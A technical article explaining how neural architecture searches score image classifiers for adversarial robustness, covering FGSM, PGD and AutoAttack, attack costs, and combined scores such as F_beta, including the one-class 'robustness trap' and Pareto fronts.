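# Scoring neural architectures for adversarial robustness during automated search

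## Architecture search and adversarial attacks: the background

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program proposes many candidate designs, scores each one and keeps those that score best. The score is usually accuracy on held-out data. Some searches also aim for adversarial robustness, meaning that the network still gives correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. To score robustness, a search normally has to attack its candidates, often thousands of them, so it uses attacks that need little compute. These attacks miss many of the changes that would fool a network, and the resulting errors in the scores can change which design the search selects.

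### The search loop

White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace the idea to the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only after a 2017 paper by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le. They define the task as follows. Given a search space A (the set of all designs the search may propose), a dataset, a training procedure and a limit on time or computation, find the design with the highest validation accuracy after training. Most methods approximate the solution to a problem with two levels:

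minimise L_val(w*(a), a) over all designs a in A, where w*(a) = the weights w that minimise L_train(w, a)

Here L_train and L_val are the losses (numerical measures of error) on training and validation data. The outer level chooses a design and the inner level finds its weights. In practice, the search runs in a loop. It proposes a design, trains its weights or takes them from a supernet (one large network whose weights many candidates share), and scores the result. The score helps determine what to keep and what to propose next.

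Search spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰. According to White and colleagues, the most popular kind is cell-based, where the search designs a small module, called a cell, and copies of it are stacked in a fixed outer skeleton. NAS-Bench-101, a well-known cell-based benchmark, contains 423,624 designs. The space of DARTS, a widely used search method, contains about 10¹⁸, so any search there will cover only a tiny fraction of it.

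Random search, the simplest way to explore such a space, draws designs independently, scores them and keeps the best. Local search starts from one design, scores its neighbours, for instance those that differ from it in a single operation, and moves to the best one, repeating until no neighbour scores higher. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and replaces low scorers with altered or recombined copies of high scorers. *HERCULES*, a survey by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), describes evolutionary methods as a common choice when a search has several objectives, as it does when designs are scored on both accuracy and robustness. It also lists reinforcement learning and large language models among the ways to propose designs.

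Gradient-based search needs what *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) calls a continuous relaxation of the search space. In DARTS, each connection in a cell computes a weighted mixture of eight candidate operations during the search. Because the mixing weights are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them. At the end, the search converts each mixture back into a discrete choice. This is fast, but it requires a score with a usable gradient, while the other three kinds of search need only a numerical score.

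The harm from a scoring error also depends on the kind of search. In random search, an error matters only when the program picks the winner. Local, evolutionary and gradient-based methods use the score to decide where to search next, so the same error can pull the whole search towards designs whose scores are too high.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Take an image x that a network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a valid image x + δ that lies close to x but receives a different class. "Close" needs a measure of distance and a limit, and the limit is the perturbation budget ε. Two measures dominate:

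L∞: the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, is at most ε

L2: the square root of the summed squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²), is at most ε

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. These budgets come from the literature, where researchers chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same.

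The two budgets permit different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Under the L∞ budget, an attacker can change every value by about 0.03. Under the L2 budget, an attacker can change all the values equally by only about 0.009, or change a single value by half its range.

### FGSM, on paper and with numbers

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells how the error would change if each input value rose slightly. Each value then moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error:

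x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label.

For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and assign class A when s is positive. The point (0.5, 0.4) belongs to class A and has the score 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier labels it correctly. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this point is roughly (−1.35, 0.90), whose signs are (−1, +1). For ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.5). The new score is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the classifier now gets the class wrong.

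The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights: 0.1 × (3 + 2). Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a linear classifier no other change within the L∞ budget can do more harm. FGSM is exact here. At ε = 0.03 the score could fall by at most 0.15, to 0.05, and the point would be provably safe. (Under an L2 budget of 0.1 the worst possible fall is 0.1 × √13, or about 0.36.)

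The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes to an image can cause misclassification. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%.

### PGD

Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at x is a reliable guide only near x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the L∞ version as

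xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞ this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. For L2, the attack uses the gradient divided by its length instead of its sign. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

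Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps strengthen an attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training, and tested it with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD-20. The network's apparent robustness fell by ten percentage points from FGSM to PGD-20 only because the attack was stronger.

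### AutoAttack

PGD can fail if its step size is badly chosen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes that choice. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. This first run takes 100 steps and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

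The second attack is also Auto-PGD, but with a different loss and a target. It pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class at a time, for nine classes in all, which covers every wrong answer on CIFAR-10. The gradient of cross-entropy can shrink to zero when a network is extremely confident, and multiplying all the network's outputs by a constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein's loss avoids this problem by dividing the gap between two class scores by another gap between scores, so the constant cancels.

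FAB, the third attack, instead looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. It uses a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class, again for nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network up to 5,000 times. It is included for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

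A network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.14% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks run separately, and to 44.04% under all four together. The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks fool the network on partly different images.

### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Robust accuracy in the strict sense does not mention any attack. Croce and colleagues define it as the fraction of test points that the classifier gets right for every allowed perturbation:

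robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ within the budget }

where f(x) is the class the network assigns to x, and n is the number of test images. One bad δ is enough to disqualify an image.

Checking every δ is difficult. Modern networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Once the on-or-off state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the check is easy, but 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of such networks, shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known procedure is fast in every case. The method avoids enumerating most combinations but is still slow on small networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that it can take a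 few hours to check a single data point for a network with 300 hidden units, five outputs and only five inputs, compared with 3,072 inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

An attack replaces the exhaustive check with a hunt for one counterexample, and its two possible outcomes carry different weight. If it finds a δ that changes the class, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds nothing, the image may be robust or the attack may have missed. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones plus the misses, so accuracy under any real attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. (Certification methods approach from the other side and give lower bounds, which are often far too low.)

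Attacks can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one model it gave 18.50%, but the figure fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts.

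Overestimating robustness can mislead an architecture search only when the overestimate differs between designs. If an attack inflated every candidate's robustness by ten points, the order of candidates would not change and the search would keep the right one.

### What an attack costs

Whether a search can run AutoAttack on every candidate depends on how much compute the attack takes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues) measures an attack's compute in forward passes (the network computes an output) and backward passes (it computes a gradient), because the work per iteration varies between attacks. Excluding the final pass that checks the result, FGSM needs one of each per image and PGD-20 needs 20 of each.

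The amount of computation AutoAttack needs depends on the network, because each attack runs only on the images for which all previous attacks failed. An image for which every attack fails goes through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted the passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a large, adversarially trained network. The cumulative average per image was 196 after the first attack, 1,440 after the second, 3,290 after the third and 6,683 after the fourth. On a much weaker network, where early attacks succeeded on most images, the average after all four was 1,818.

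For a search that scores 10,000 candidates on 1,000 images each, the first of these networks implies the following.

| Attack | Passes per image | Passes for the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 20 million |
| PGD-20 | 40 | 400 million |
| AutoAttack | about 6,700 | about 67 billion |

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18-sized network with a single graphics processor, which took about nine minutes per 1,000 images. Testing ten thousand such candidates on 1,000 images each would take that processor roughly two months.

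Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adversarial Robustness* that a standard DARTS network trains for 600 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. With 50,000 training images, that comes to about 60 million forward and backward passes, roughly as many as AutoAttack needs for the full test set of 10,000 images. Adding AutoAttack to a search that trains every candidate from scratch would therefore roughly double the computation. Few searches have the compute for that much training, and when candidates take their weights from a supernet instead, the attack becomes the largest computational load. Searches therefore use an attack proxy, a fast attack such as FGSM whose result stands in for robustness while the search runs.

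### Comparing two rankings

A proxy needs to rank the candidates correctly, but it doesn't need to predict their exact robustness. Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the candidates, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Five of the networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 serve as an example. All had standard training, on unaltered images only, and were attacked using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

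| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Rank | Accuracy under PGD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 66.08% | 1 | 11.10% | 3 |
| PC-DARTS | 60.55% | 2 | 9.84% | 4 |
| DARTS | 58.53% | 3 | 7.09% | 5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 53.53% | 4 | 26.21% | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.43% | 5 | 24.27% | 2 |

Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each network's two ranks. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, which sum to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

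Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of networks. Five networks form ten pairs, and a pair is concordant if both attacks rank the same network higher. Here four pairs are concordant and six are discordant, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The two measures have the same sign here, but their values are not interchangeable, so a ρ from one paper should not be compared with a τ from another.

A search that scored these five networks by FGSM would keep NSGA-Net, which has less than half the accuracy of DenseNet-169 under PGD. Five networks are a tiny sample, and over all ten that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested, ρ is about −0.28. The top three in the table came from architecture searches, and people designed the other two. Within each group, FGSM and PGD rank the networks in the same order. A search normally compares designs from one search space, so a proxy may work much better in practice than this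 mixed set suggests.

High correlation does not guarantee a good choice either. If a proxy ordered five networks correctly except for swapping the best two, ρ would be 0.9 and τ would be 0.8, but the search would still keep the second-best network. How much that matters depends on how far apart the two networks' scores are under a strong attack. The practical question is therefore when the proxy leads to the same choice as a strong attack, rather than whether the two agree overall.

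## Combining clean and attacked accuracy into one score

A search that tests each candidate network with and without an attack produces two accuracy scores per network. A network that scores higher on both is the better choice, but often one network has higher clean accuracy and another has higher accuracy under attack. The search then needs a rule for weighing the two scores, and different rules can select different networks from the same measurements.

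### What the attacked figure counts

Suppose a network classifies N_c of N test images correctly, and S of those stay correct after an attack. Its clean accuracy is C = N_c/N and its robust accuracy is R = S/N. Conditional attacked accuracy divides by the smaller number, A = S/N_c, so

R = C × A

The conditional figure is never lower than the overall one. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) reports 47.88% conditional and 44.76% overall accuracy for the same network under FGSM. The gap is small because the network is accurate on clean images, but at a clean accuracy of 50% the conditional figure would be double the overall one.

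The two figures can also order networks differently, as with these two invented ones, each tested on 1,000 images.

| Network | Correct before the attack | Correct after it | Conditional A | Overall R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 950 | 475 | 50% | 47.5% |
| W | 800 | 440 | 55% | 44% |

W has higher conditional accuracy than V, but V gives more correct answers both with and without an attack. A search that ranked networks by A alone would therefore keep W.

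To separate fragility from ordinary error, researchers measure accuracy under attack relative to clean accuracy. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks with binary weights, divides attacked accuracy by clean accuracy because its models differ in clean accuracy. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same ratio but warns that an untrained model with random outputs would score a perfect 1, so it compares only networks with similar clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) attacks only the images a network classifies correctly but reports accuracy over the whole test set, so its score also counts ordinary errors.

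### Attacked accuracy alone

The simplest score is R by itself. RobNet, one of the searches that Gambella and colleagues survey, takes candidates from a supernet, fine-tunes them with a few epochs of adversarial training and evaluates their accuracy under attack. R takes some account of clean accuracy because it can't exceed C, so a network with 50% robust accuracy has at least 50% clean accuracy. But clean accuracy above that minimum doesn't raise the score. Two networks with R = 50% tie even if one has C = 55% and the other C = 90%. Conditional accuracy doesn't set any minimum for clean accuracy.

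### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives clean accuracy a value of its own:

score = C + λR

In the weighted sum C + λR, where C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, one point of clean accuracy is always worth 1/λ points of robust accuracy. The weight λ can be related to how often inputs are attacked. If attackers alter a share q of a network's inputs, and their attacks are as strong as the one in the test, the network classifies (1 − q)C + qR of all inputs correctly. This ranks candidates in the same order as the weighted sum with λ = q/(1 − q). Devaguptapu and colleagues compared DARTS and DenseNet-169 under PGD. DARTS had 97.03% clean accuracy and 7.09% robust accuracy, while DenseNet-169 had 94.74% and 26.21%. At these accuracies, DenseNet-169 classifies more inputs correctly overall once attackers alter more than about 11% of them.

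Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, used the plain sum, with λ = 1. They changed the score in two existing search programs, DeepArchitect and SMASH, from clean accuracy to clean accuracy plus accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial images. They had made these images by attacking other networks. Clean error rose from 11% to 25% for the DeepArchitect designs and from 4% to 23% for the SMASH designs.

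It would be easy to blame the weight for this loss of accuracy, but the SMASH figures point elsewhere. The network from the new search had 77% clean accuracy and 18% on the adversarial images, a total of 95 points. SMASH's earlier network, with 96% clean accuracy, would have scored at least 96 even if it had failed on every adversarial image. The new search therefore did worse by its own measure than a search that ignored robustness, so at least part of the loss came from the search procedure. (Kotyan and Vargas's own search, in a larger space, reached 82% and 58%.)

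*Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks* (Xie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner test of adding a robustness term, though outside image classification. Xie, Chang and colleagues searched for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where an attacker adds or removes connections. They ran the search with the score "accuracy + λ × robustness" and again without the second term. On Cora, a standard graph of scientific papers, the robustness term lowered clean accuracy from 84.29% to 83.81%. With a quarter of the connections changed, the network found using the term had 67.23% accuracy, compared with 41.20% for the network found without it.

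Xie and colleagues measure robustness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than accuracy. The divergence measures how far the network's output probabilities move when the input changes, and it is given a minus sign so that smaller movements score higher. Because its scale differs from that of accuracy, λ has to convert between the two scales as well as set their relative importance. A network that gave the same output for every input would get the best possible robustness value, zero, and only the accuracy term would lower its score.

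### The Harmonic Robustness Score and F_β

With a plain sum, a network can make up for having almost no robustness with high clean accuracy. Devaguptapu and colleagues proposed the Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS) to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of clean and attacked accuracy:

HRS = 2CA / (C + A)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs and is zero if either is zero. DenseNet-169 and DARTS have fairly close ordinary averages, 60.5% and 52.1%, but their HRS values are 41.06% and 13.21%. Devaguptapu and colleagues use overall attacked accuracy in the formula, while Valentim and colleagues use conditional attacked accuracy in the weighted form below, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

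The weighted form is

F_β = (1 + β²)CA / (C + β²A)

F_β equals the HRS when β = 1, approaches C as β grows, and approaches A as β shrinks towards zero. Valentim and colleagues chose β = 4 for their search, to favour clean accuracy. Devaguptapu and colleagues also give a weighted version, but they attach β² to the other term, so a larger β favours attacked accuracy. β = 4 in one paper therefore corresponds to β = 1/4 in the other, and copying the value without the formula reverses the intended preference.

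### What a point of clean accuracy is worth

β = 4 does not mean that clean accuracy counts four times as much, or sixteen times. To find out what it does mean, rewrite the formula as

1/F_β = (1/A + β²/C) / (1 + β²)

Two networks have the same score when 1/A + β²/C is the same for both. If C changes by a small amount dC and A by dA, the score stays constant when

−dA/A² − β² dC/C² = 0, which gives dA/dC = −β²(A/C)²

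One point of clean accuracy is therefore worth β²(A/C)² points of attacked accuracy. The best network in the search by Valentim and colleagues had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%:

F₄ = 17 × 0.8749 × 0.3325 / (0.8749 + 16 × 0.3325) = 0.798

exchange rate = 16 × (33.25/87.49)² ≈ 2.3

At this point, the search would trade one point of clean accuracy for about 2.3 points of attacked accuracy. This rate holds for small changes, and the exact figure for a full point is 2.5. With β = 1, the same network scores 0.482 and the rate is 0.14, so the search would trade almost seven points of clean accuracy for one point of attacked accuracy.

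The trade-off rate between clean and attacked accuracy depends on the network as well as on β. The following values are the number of points of attacked accuracy that one point of clean accuracy is worth when clean accuracy is 90%.

| Attacked accuracy A | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 22.5% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 16 |

At β = 4, a small gain in attacked accuracy (A) raises F₄ as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy (C) when A is a quarter of C. Below that ratio, the gain in attacked accuracy raises the score more, even though the weight is meant to favour clean accuracy. The same formula can therefore favour clean accuracy under a weak attack and attacked accuracy under a strong one, because the strong attack lowers A.

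David Hand and Peter Christen consider this kind of variation a basic flaw. Their subject is record linkage, where programs decide which entries in two databases refer to the same person, and where researchers combine two measures of success, precision and recall, with the same harmonic mean. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that the harmonic mean is also a weighted sum whose weights depend on the method under evaluation. For the HRS, the identity is

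HRS = [C/(C + A)] · A + [A/(C + A)] · C

In this sum, attacked accuracy has a weight of 0.78 for DenseNet-169 and 0.93 for DARTS. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of two goals should depend on the problem and the user, and should be the same for every method in a comparison.

Devaguptapu and colleagues wanted this shift in weights. They chose the harmonic mean because it reflects extreme differences better than the ordinary average does. If a network is useless under attack, a user may well refuse to accept another point of clean accuracy as compensation. But this reasoning is wrong for a system that faces attacks on a known share of its inputs. In that case, the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy is constant, so a weighted sum fits better.

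### How the weight alone reverses a ranking

The three networks below are invented. Their measurements stay fixed and only the weight changes.

| Network | C | A | F₁ | F₄ | F₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 20% | 0.330 | 0.778 | **0.916** |
| Y | 85% | 35% | 0.496 | **0.784** | 0.838 |
| Z | 80% | 50% | **0.615** | 0.773 | 0.795 |

Each of the three networks scores highest at one value of β, and the ranking at β = 10 is the reverse of the ranking at β = 1. At β = 4 the three scores are within about 0.01 of each other, so a small error in any measurement could change which network ranks first.

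Real networks can have scores just as close. Valentim and colleagues put two networks through long standard training. One reached 95.55% clean and 39.73% attacked accuracy, and the other reached 93.47% and 47.88%. The more robust network scores higher at β = 4, by 0.885 to 0.883, but the one with higher clean accuracy scores higher at β = 5, by 0.907 to 0.902. The order changes at β ≈ 4.3, and it is hard to find a reason to choose β = 4 over β = 5.

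### The classifier that always gives the same answer

Consider a network that assigns every image to the class "cat". On a test set with ten equally common classes, it classifies 10% of the images correctly. No attack can change its output, because the output doesn't depend on the input, so every correct answer survives. It has C = 10% and a conditional A of 100%, and

F₄ = 17 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 16) ≈ 0.106

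An accurate network whose correct answers almost all fail under attack, with C = 90% and A = 0.1%, scores

F₄ = 17 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.016) ≈ 0.017

The useless classifier scores six times higher. Valentim and colleagues call this problem a "robustness trap". In their preliminary experiments, the search occasionally converged on networks that predicted one class for most images.

The one-class classifier outscores other networks mainly when their attacked accuracy is near zero. Under F₄, a network with C = 90% overtakes it once the network's conditional accuracy reaches about 0.7%. Under F₁, the network needs about 10%, which is much harder to reach with only standard training.

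Ranking by overall robust accuracy R can also favor a one-class classifier, though conditional accuracy A makes the problem worse. The one-class classifier has a robust accuracy of 10%, while four of the five searched networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 scored between 3.22% and 9.84% under PGD. A search that ranked by R alone would have placed the one-class classifier above all four. Adding clean accuracy C to R avoids this mistake, since the one-class classifier scores only 0.2, but adding C to A gives it 1.1, more than the accurate network's 0.901.

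Valentim and colleagues added two safeguards. The first limits the share of predictions in any one class to 1 − 1/k for k classes, or 90% on CIFAR-10. If a network exceeds this limit, or if its training loss becomes infinite or undefined, the search skips the attack and penalises the network's score. This also saves computation, because checking the limit requires only the predictions on clean images.

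The second guard is a warm-up phase in which the score is clean accuracy alone. When the population's average score reaches 0.80, the search has accurate networks to build on and switches permanently to F₄. The slowest of the five runs took 29 of its 100 generations to switch, even though all the runs started from a design already known to do well on CIFAR-10.

Both guards can fail. A network that recognises only two of the ten classes and divides its predictions equally between them easily passes the 90% threshold. With C = 20% and A = 90%, its F₄ is 0.21, twice that of the one-class classifier. The warm-up protects against such a network only if the accurate candidates also keep some accuracy under attack. A network with C = 85% and A = 15% has an F₄ of 0.67 and outscores the two-class network, but if a stronger attack reduces its A to 0.1%, its score falls below 0.02 and the two-class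 network would replace it. Requiring a minimum clean accuracy throughout the search would exclude both kinds of degenerate network, whatever the attack.

### Pareto fronts

A search can also keep the two accuracies separate. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The networks that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and the search returns all of them. X, Y and Z in the table above form such a front. A network with C = 80% and A = 30% would not belong to it, because Y is more accurate on both measures.

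The usual algorithm is NSGA-II, an evolutionary method. In each generation it merges the parents with their offspring and sorts them into layers. The first layer holds the networks that no other network dominates, the second holds those that only networks in the first layer dominate, and so on. It fills the next generation layer by layer. When a layer is too large to fit, it keeps the networks whose neighbours in that layer are farthest away, so the front stays spread out. *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021) applies NSGA-II to clean accuracy and attacked accuracy, and *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, lists model size as that search's third objective. The survey covers some robust searches that use a front and others that use a combined score.

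Without a single score, progress is harder to measure. A common substitute is hypervolume, the area between the Pareto front and a fixed reference point with high clean and attacked errors. Suppose two networks have clean and attacked errors of (10%, 70%) and (15%, 60%), and the reference point is (20%, 80%). Each network's point forms a rectangle of 100 square percentage points with the reference point. The rectangles overlap by 50, so the hypervolume is 150. It grows when the search finds a network that extends the front.

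In *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and Jin (2021) ran NSGA-II with clean error as one objective and error under a randomly chosen attack as the other. The search evaluated 1,500 candidates, each trained for 15 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and ended with a front of four networks. They then trained all four on the full 50,000 images for 30 epochs.

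| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MORNet-V1-1 | 83.86% | 37.72% |
| MORNet-V1-2 | 83.29% | 36.21% |
| MORNet-V1-3 | 84.10% | 39.71% |
| MORNet-V1-4 | 84.24% | 38.28% |

After the longer training, the third and fourth networks dominate the first two, so only half of the front is left. The remaining trade-off is 0.14 points of clean accuracy against 1.43 points under PGD. The original front was based on brief, noisy measurements, and most of its trade-offs disappeared when the measurements improved. Liu and Jin also ran a search on clean accuracy alone. Its winner reached 83.58% clean accuracy and 36.97% under PGD, lower on both than three of the four networks in the table. This search did not find the highest clean accuracy even though that was its only goal, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these small differences.

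A front can also contain networks that no weighted sum would select. With the score C + λA, X scores highest when λ is below 0.5 and Z when it is above, so Y is never selected. Yet Y is the right choice for someone who needs at least 85% clean accuracy and wants as much robustness as possible. F_β can select some of these networks because its lines of equal score are curved, and F₄ selects Y.

### Descending both losses at once

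Because accuracy changes in jumps, gradient-based searches work with losses instead. Most of them also use a weighted sum. They adjust the operations' mixing weights, α, to reduce

L_clean(α) + λ L_adv(α)

where L_clean is the loss on unaltered validation images and L_adv the loss on attacked ones. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, object that the result depends heavily on λ, and that a step which reduces the sum may increase one of the two losses. Their method, ARNAS, instead looks for a direction that reduces both.

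Let g be the gradient of the clean loss and h that of the adversarial loss. At each step, ARNAS finds the mixture d = γg + (1 − γ)h, with γ between 0 and 1, that has the smallest length. There is an exact formula for the weight:

γ = (h − g)·h / ‖g − h‖², cut off at 0 and 1

A small enough step against d then lowers both losses. For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (−0.5, 1), which partly conflict, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.54 and d ≈ (0.31, 0.46). The products d·g and d·h are both about 0.31, so both losses fall at the same rate. A fixed sum with λ = 0.1 would use the direction g + 0.1h = (0.95, 0.1), whose product with h is −0.375, so the clean loss would fall but the adversarial loss would rise.

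If the shortest mixture has length zero, no direction improves both losses, and the method stops at what is called a Pareto-stationary point. There may be many such points, and the method stops at the first one it reaches, so it yields one compromise and gives the user little control over which. The method also still involves a weight, since ARNAS multiplies the adversarial loss by 0.1 before computing the mixture, which affects the direction.

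Ou, Feng and Sun compared their method, ARNAS, with the fixed sum in the same search space. After adversarial training, the network found by ARNAS had 85.92% clean accuracy, against 85.04% for the one found with the fixed sum, and was also more accurate under PGD-20. The comparison covers only one fixed sum, so it doesn't show that ARNAS would also outperform a sum with a better choice of λ.

Results from an earlier version of the method suggest some caution in using losses as scores. In *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) first reduced only the adversarial loss, then added the clean loss in a second stage. When they ran the second stage alone, the validation losses fell smoothly but the resulting networks performed badly in testing. They suspect this is a limitation of gradient-based search in general. The search computes the losses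 on the supernet, but the test is run on the discrete network extracted from it.

### One score or a front

A single score ranks all candidates, so the program can always choose which of two to keep, a run ends with one winner, and anyone can compare two runs by one number. It also needs no special algorithm, so Kotyan and Vargas could add robustness to existing search programs by changing only the function that evaluated the networks. If the user already knows how much clean accuracy to trade for attacked accuracy, for instance from an estimate of how often attacks occur, searching for a whole Pareto front would waste computation on networks the user will never want.

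However, users seldom know how to weight the two accuracies. Hand and Christen point out that even doctors find it very difficult to say how much worse one kind of diagnostic error is than another. With a Pareto front, the user can decide after seeing the available networks. Deciding whether to trade two points of clean accuracy for eight points under FGSM is easier than choosing β. For every reasonable weight, the front also contains the highest-scoring network, because any score that rises with both C and A ranks a dominated network below the one that dominates it.

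But a front alone does not exclude the one-class classifier. If the second objective is conditional accuracy, a network with A = 100% stays on the front until another reaches 100% with a higher C, which may never happen in practice. If it is overall accuracy, the one-class classifier drops off the front as soon as any network exceeds 10% on both measures. Fronts also become unwieldy as objectives are added, so Liu and Jin decided against a separate objective for each attack.

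The two approaches are easy to combine if a search records C and R for every candidate, whatever score it uses. Researchers can then recompute the ranking for a range of weights without evaluating any network again. If the same network ranks first at every weight, the choice of weight hardly matters. If the top network changes between β = 4 and β = 5, the leading candidates at those weights are worth testing again with longer training and a stronger attack.

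## How candidates are trained before they are attacked

Only a trained network has clean and robust accuracy, so a search must give each candidate weights before attacking it, and the source of those weights affects the score. In one widely used search space, networks with standard training lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, while the best design in the same space keeps about 48% with adversarial training. The training method can also change how the designs rank, which matters more for a search than the size of the scores.

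### Three sources of weights

Standard training does not reward robustness, so an attack on the trained network measures how much robustness the design acquires as a by-product. Each image requires one gradient computation per pass through the training data (an epoch).

Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst altered version the attacker can find:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with each maximum taken over all δᵢ within the budget

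For every batch, the program uses PGD to approximate the maximum by attacking the network in its current state, then updates the weights on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps, each image needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training in its setup is more than ten times as computationally demanding as standard training. After adversarial training, the score measures how well a design can learn to resist an attack, given a particular training recipe.

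A candidate can also inherit its weights from a supernet. The search trains the supernet once, switches off the parts that a candidate lacks and attacks what remains. Evaluating each additional candidate then takes very little compute. But the shared weights are trained to work for millions of designs, so a candidate's score depends on both its design and how well the shared weights suit it.

### Two benchmarks of the same 6,466 networks

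Two groups of researchers have tested every design in the search space of NAS-Bench-201, an earlier benchmark of clean accuracy. One group tested the designs after standard training and the other after adversarial training. The cell in this space has four nodes and six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip (which passes the input on unchanged) or zero (which removes the connection). That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Skips and zeros make many of them equivalent, which leaves 6,466 different networks.

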